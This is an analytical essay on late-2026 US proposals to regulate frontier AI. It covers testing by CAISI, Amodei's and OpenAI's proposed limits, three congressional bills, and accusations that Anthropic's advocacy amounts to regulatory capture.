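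Under the last rule, once models reached a capability threshold, the government would block the training or use of Heron's successor unless safety and security had improved to match. A regulator would have to set the threshold and judge the lab's evidence that its safeguards were good enough. Capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody has even a rough scale for judging whether safety has kept up with them. Lifland would rather cap the computation that labs may use for AI research. Officials can measure computation more easily than they can judge a safety argument, but a cap would not stop researchers from finding better ways to use the same chips.

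### Capacity and the power to block

The most detailed study of what outside testing would require is Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology. It annotates the federal framework that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic published a rival one. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before release. Under this plan, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

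Khan objected that such a system "binds least when capacity is thinnest". If CAISI had too few staff to finish testing a dangerous model, the model would go on sale. Disclosure and lawsuits would still pressure the company, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan suggested a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission. An advantage of OpenAI's design is that no single official can censor a product.

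Amodei's plans would give the government the power to block, but an agency may lack the capacity to use that power well. Khan found no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, and no real pool of qualified private auditors. A House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expected a shortage of experts, whom the labs can pay more, to be a bigger constraint than computing power. Khan argued that because there are only about five frontier labs, the government might do better to test models itself than to build a private auditing industry from nothing. That would also avoid having labs pay their own auditors.

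Whoever writes the tests strongly influences what the law means in practice. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its methods with the labs and to use the labs' own measurements. Khan warned that a neutral statute built on such benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime", and recommended that CAISI keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. Some dependence on the labs is hard to avoid, because most of the people who understand frontier models have worked there.

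Delegation can also be slow. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Khan noted that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents they must report. If Congress overrode state AI laws before CAISI had working tests, the states' rules would disappear before anything replaced them. An adaptable AI law therefore needs money and staff from the start, and interim rules that apply until the regulator is ready.

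### OpenAI's limits and the White House accord

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's five principles. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

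This resembles Amodei's last principle but lacks most of the details needed to apply it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, concluded that this amounted to saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since Altman and Brockman accepted that a lab should stop if it cannot show adequate safeguards. But if the lab itself decides what is adequate, Downes is right about the practical effect. The proposal also leaves open whether OpenAI still thinks, as it did in June, that the government's evaluators should have no power to block.

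Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, a score calculated from pretraining loss, and to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity is poorly suited to that threshold because it doesn't measure whether people can follow a model's reasoning or detect deception. A limit set in perplexity could also have missed most of the growth in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's score barely moved over that time. At best, a regulator could use perplexity to decide when to look more closely.

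Amodei wrote that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Such checks can start much sooner than a statute. But a company that withdraws from a voluntary accord breaks no law, and a later administration can abandon the accord.

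### The bills in Congress

On 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals before it. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act the day before, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

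| Proposal | Binding federal standards | Who tests | Power to block | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | None | Independent organisations | Yes | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Licence required before release | Independent organisations | Yes | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside labs | Yes | Stronger state laws survive |

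The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan. Evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's wait is a single numerical rule, whereas the draft would give CAISI a general power to choose the rule. That makes the draft more adaptable, but companies would find it harder to predict what the law will require.

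Most of the bill's measures would start after an 18-month delay, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues give no start dates for the other two bills.

The three proposals agree on state law, a sharp change from earlier in the year. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would let the federal government block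 models and would also override state laws. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law.

None of the three bills can become law quickly. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will be friendlier, because Democrats won the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Sponsors will therefore need Republican votes, and so far only the SAFE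 AI Act has a Republican supporter.

### Arbitrary and political decisions

A government that can block any model it judges unsafe could also punish a company that criticises the president or favour one that supports him. The more the law leaves to officials' judgement, the harder it is to prove abuse. For example, the administration's June order restricting Anthropic's newest models cited undefined security concerns. By October it was running what Conner (2026) described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* as a de facto licensing regime, under a framework it had not published. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it, let alone whether officials were treating companies alike.

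Companies can also sway a flexible regulator. Khan observed that an "adaptive" institution is also a "discretionary" one, and that the most technically capable party it deals with will always be able to influence its standards.

In June Amodei said the power to block should cover only his four named risks and called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In November he asked for a "well-defined administrative process" but did not define one. Khan was more specific, pointing to the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires an agency changing a binding rule to publish the proposal, invite comments and give reasons. Courts can strike down arbitrary decisions. Khan also recommended conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods for officials who come from the labs.

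These protections against arbitrary power can bring back the delay that delegation was supposed to avoid, since federal rulemaking often takes more than a year. One answer is a regulator that revises its general standards through public consultation but could halt a single dangerous model at once, for a short fixed period, with written reasons that a court can review. American law already allows agencies to skip consultation for good cause, though courts interpret that exception narrowly.

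Too much protection would defeat the purpose. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill leaked from Anthropic in October arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. If officials had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, they could seldom act on the uncertain evidence from tests of a new model.

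## Whether the labs' warnings are self-serving

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it governs. Other critics accuse the labs of wanting a cartel, or of advertising their products by warning about them. Some safety advocates complain instead that Anthropic asks for too little. These charges rest on different facts, and some have much better support than others.

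### The cost to smaller developers

Sacks's main argument is about fixed costs, since an audit may cost a small developer almost as much as a large one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that big labs can absorb such costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

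How much this matters depends on the law's threshold. Sacks objects to a compute threshold of 10^25 operations when leading models take about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). As a hypothetical example, suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train and compliance costs $5 million. A model at the threshold would use about one hundredth of the compute, so it would cost about $10 million to train on the same hardware. Compliance would add 0.5% to the cost of the leading model and 50% to the cost of the smaller one.

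A threshold of 10^25 operations would also cover some old models. Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model is trained on) and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford training runs of that size.

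The 10^25 figure comes from the draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October. Sacks attacked the bill at the time in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), but conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". According to Parekh, Amodei's November plan has that limit, so Sacks's objection is stronger against the draft than against the essay he was answering on 30 November.

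*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that even the draft uses a $500 million revenue test as well as computation, and describes its main duties as falling on the biggest labs. Amodei points to similar revenue tests in California and New York as protection for small companies, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that these tests spare them higher compliance costs. The draft gives startups some reason to worry because it adds the computation used in any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. On a broad reading, a startup that customises a large open-weight model could become a "frontier developer" because of computation that someone else paid for.

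In August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but this particular licence might still be unaffordable. The cost objection is a good reason to set the threshold higher, raise it over time and say plainly that fine-tuning someone else's model doesn't count, but it is a weak reason to exempt the few companies that spend billions on training.

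### Open-weight rivals and antitrust

The labs also have a commercial reason to want rules that burden open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Patience argues in *Edition 15* (2026) that these models limit what the labs can charge even if they never win much of the market. In October Meta gave away an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two desktop computers. A business that can use it has less reason to pay Anthropic a high price.

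Some of the rules Amodei wants would especially burden developers of open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it if testers later find a danger, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A careful regulator would therefore demand more evidence of safety before an open-weight release.

But the same fact gives the regulator a good reason to be stricter. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. Stricter rules here would serve both a lab's commercial interest and public safety, so a lab's support for them reveals little about its motive. The commercial benefit might also be smaller than it appears, because American law would not bind the Chinese developers of many leading open-weight models.

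The cartel charge is about agreements between the labs. In September Amodei proposed that democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI. US antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit output, because customers then pay more or get less. An agreement to improve models more slowly might break that rule, so the labs could need an exemption. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the retort "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

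A shared slowdown could save the labs money, because each could spend less without falling behind the others. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be a good sales pitch.

A statute would remove most of the legal problem. A company that obeys a wait required by law is not conspiring with its rivals, and it can still compete with them on price. Amodei's November plan has the government decide the pace, which makes it less like a cartel than a private agreement would be.

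The wait could still protect the market leader, depending on how legislators wrote it. It would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", but the passage Lifland quotes does not specify what the model is compared with. If it is compared with the best model from any company, the wait mostly restrains the leader and lets its rivals catch up. If it is compared with the same company's earlier models, the wait also restrains those rivals, and the leader keeps its lead.

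### Why labs do not slow down alone

In September, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

The usual answer is that the labs face a collective-action problem. If two labs can each race or slow down, each would most like to race while the other slows down, and least like to slow down alone. Both would rather slow down together than race together, but each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race. A law that punishes racing changes these incentives, which is why Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". If a joint slowdown might break antitrust law, the labs also effectively need legal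 permission to agree to one.

This reasoning explains why a lab would not stop for long on its own, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Anthropic used it in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down slightly on its own after all.

| Voluntary step | What Amodei wants in law | Median delay Lifland projects from the voluntary step |
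|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier helps to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | About two weeks for the full automation of AI research, if Anthropic keeps up the wait |
| Pretraining of the next model postponed by at least six weeks | Government power to block training if safety has not kept up | Two to three days for dangerous capabilities |

According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as an experiment. It is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants to make compulsory. The pretraining delay runs from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of the model,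 and that no incident had prompted the decision. A commenter there, RogerDearnaley, added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up half its lead. Lifland's figure is much smaller because research continues while the training run is delayed, and he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The two judgements are compatible, since a company can lose much of its lead to a delay that barely postpones the danger.

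The delay is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic is sincere than that the public is much safer. Even as evidence of sincerity it is limited, because outsiders can't easily tell when the training run would otherwise have started, and Anthropic can drop any of these measures whenever it likes.

### Warnings around a stock-market listing

Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and his November essay less than two weeks after its stock-market debut. A company that warns its product may become too powerful to control is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, pointed out that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to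 his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

The timing alone is poor evidence of a publicity campaign. Amodei gave the Senate a similar warning in 2023, three years before the listing, and Bengio and Hinton have issued warnings though neither has an AI company to take public. Investors might also dislike a chief executive who asks the government for power to block his products. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones, which they are unlikely to want for the sake of the share price.

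However, the November essay may not have cost Anthropic much. EconoTimes also reported that Wedbush, an investment firm, did not expect the essay to materially change the company's revenue or computing costs in the near term.

### Critics who want stronger rules

Karpf mainly objects to the industry designing its own regulation. He argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, has said it could be much more aggressive.

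Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that those supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argued that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs there, while evaluators who earn similar salaries would probably depend on the same funders as Anthropic. He thought the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

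Amodei had already proposed compulsory testing in June, so Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The November plan also answers part of the objection by making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. But it leaves the problem of pay unsolved, and giving evaluators legal access to a lab will achieve little if most of them hope to work there.

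On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the dropped pause commitment. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the center's *AISN #86* (2026).

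This charge of hypocrisy differs from the charge of hype. Anyone who says Anthropic should stop racing because the race is dangerous agrees with Amodei about the danger. But the signatures cannot show how many people hold that view, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

Amodei answered this kind of criticism twelve days later. He wrote that Anthropic could raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible practices were possible, a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". For instance, job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. He admitted that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Lifland's group rejects this compromise and wants labs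 to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

### The leaked draft bill

The draft bill is the best evidence for the critics, because it shows what Anthropic was privately asking legislators for. Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency could suspend a model.

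Hashim explained that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The main bill then before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have made evaluators meet licensing requirements. Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves and take payment from the labs they assessed, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Both bills would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also have prevented the Commerce Department from ever setting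 its own standards for evaluators or for safe models. Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape their developers' control, and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the bill left out some things the company wanted, that its damage thresholds came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of a substantial power. He also promised to revise the language overriding state laws. Mowshowitz replied that when the danger is this serious, the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

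The part about state laws is the hardest to defend. In June Amodei had set out Anthropic's position that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. The draft was far weaker than that framework on blocking dangerous models.

Sacks thought the draft covered too many companies, and safety advocates thought it did too little to restrain the largest. If both are right, the law would give many firms paperwork but seldom stop the leading ones, which comes close to the classic idea of regulatory capture, although the draft's revenue test would spare many small firms. Hashim offers another explanation, that Anthropic was protecting itself from a capricious administration, which had restricted the company's newest models in June. That would also be self-interest, but aimed more at the government than at smaller rivals.

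Research on industry influence suggests that weak rules are the more common worry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who were mainly concerned that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen identified agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers take up, as a way this capture happens. These are informed opinions, not measurements of what companies achieved, but they fit the leaked draft better than Sacks's account does.

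### Telling advocacy from capture

Anthropic's warnings may serve its commercial interests, but that does not make them false. Those interests matter most where the public has to rely on Anthropic's own evidence, as it largely does for the claim that Claude is speeding up AI research. They matter much less for hacking, because the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests on OpenAI's models and found alarming results.

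A lab's support for a rule is also better evidence of sincerity if the rule would burden the lab itself. A compulsory wait would delay every leading lab, including Anthropic. Compulsory embedded evaluators would change little for Anthropic, which already has them, and would mostly burden its competitors. Anthropic's support for evaluators is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than support for a wait would be, though evaluators may still be a good idea.

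A company is more convincing when it wants rules stricter than its own practice than when it wants its current practice made compulsory. Amodei's November plan passes this test on the length of the wait and on government power over training. His support for continued liability also counts in his favor, and Mowshowitz records that in 2025 he publicly fought an attempt to bar state regulation without any federal law to replace it. The October draft fails the test on blocking, where it was weaker than a bill already before Congress.

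Agreement from people without a stake in the labs is also useful, but only if they agree on the same point. Bengio and Hinton support the claim that advanced AI is dangerous, but that does not mean they endorse Anthropic's preferred remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not run a frontier lab either, doubt that the danger justifies restricting models. The accusers are not all disinterested either, since Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in startups.

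The best evidence of Anthropic's motives will be the next bill text it gives to Congress, because legislators can copy a draft into law, while an essay commits the company to very little. If that text includes the long wait, licensed evaluators and a blocking power that officials can use in practice, the accusation of regulatory capture will be much harder to defend.
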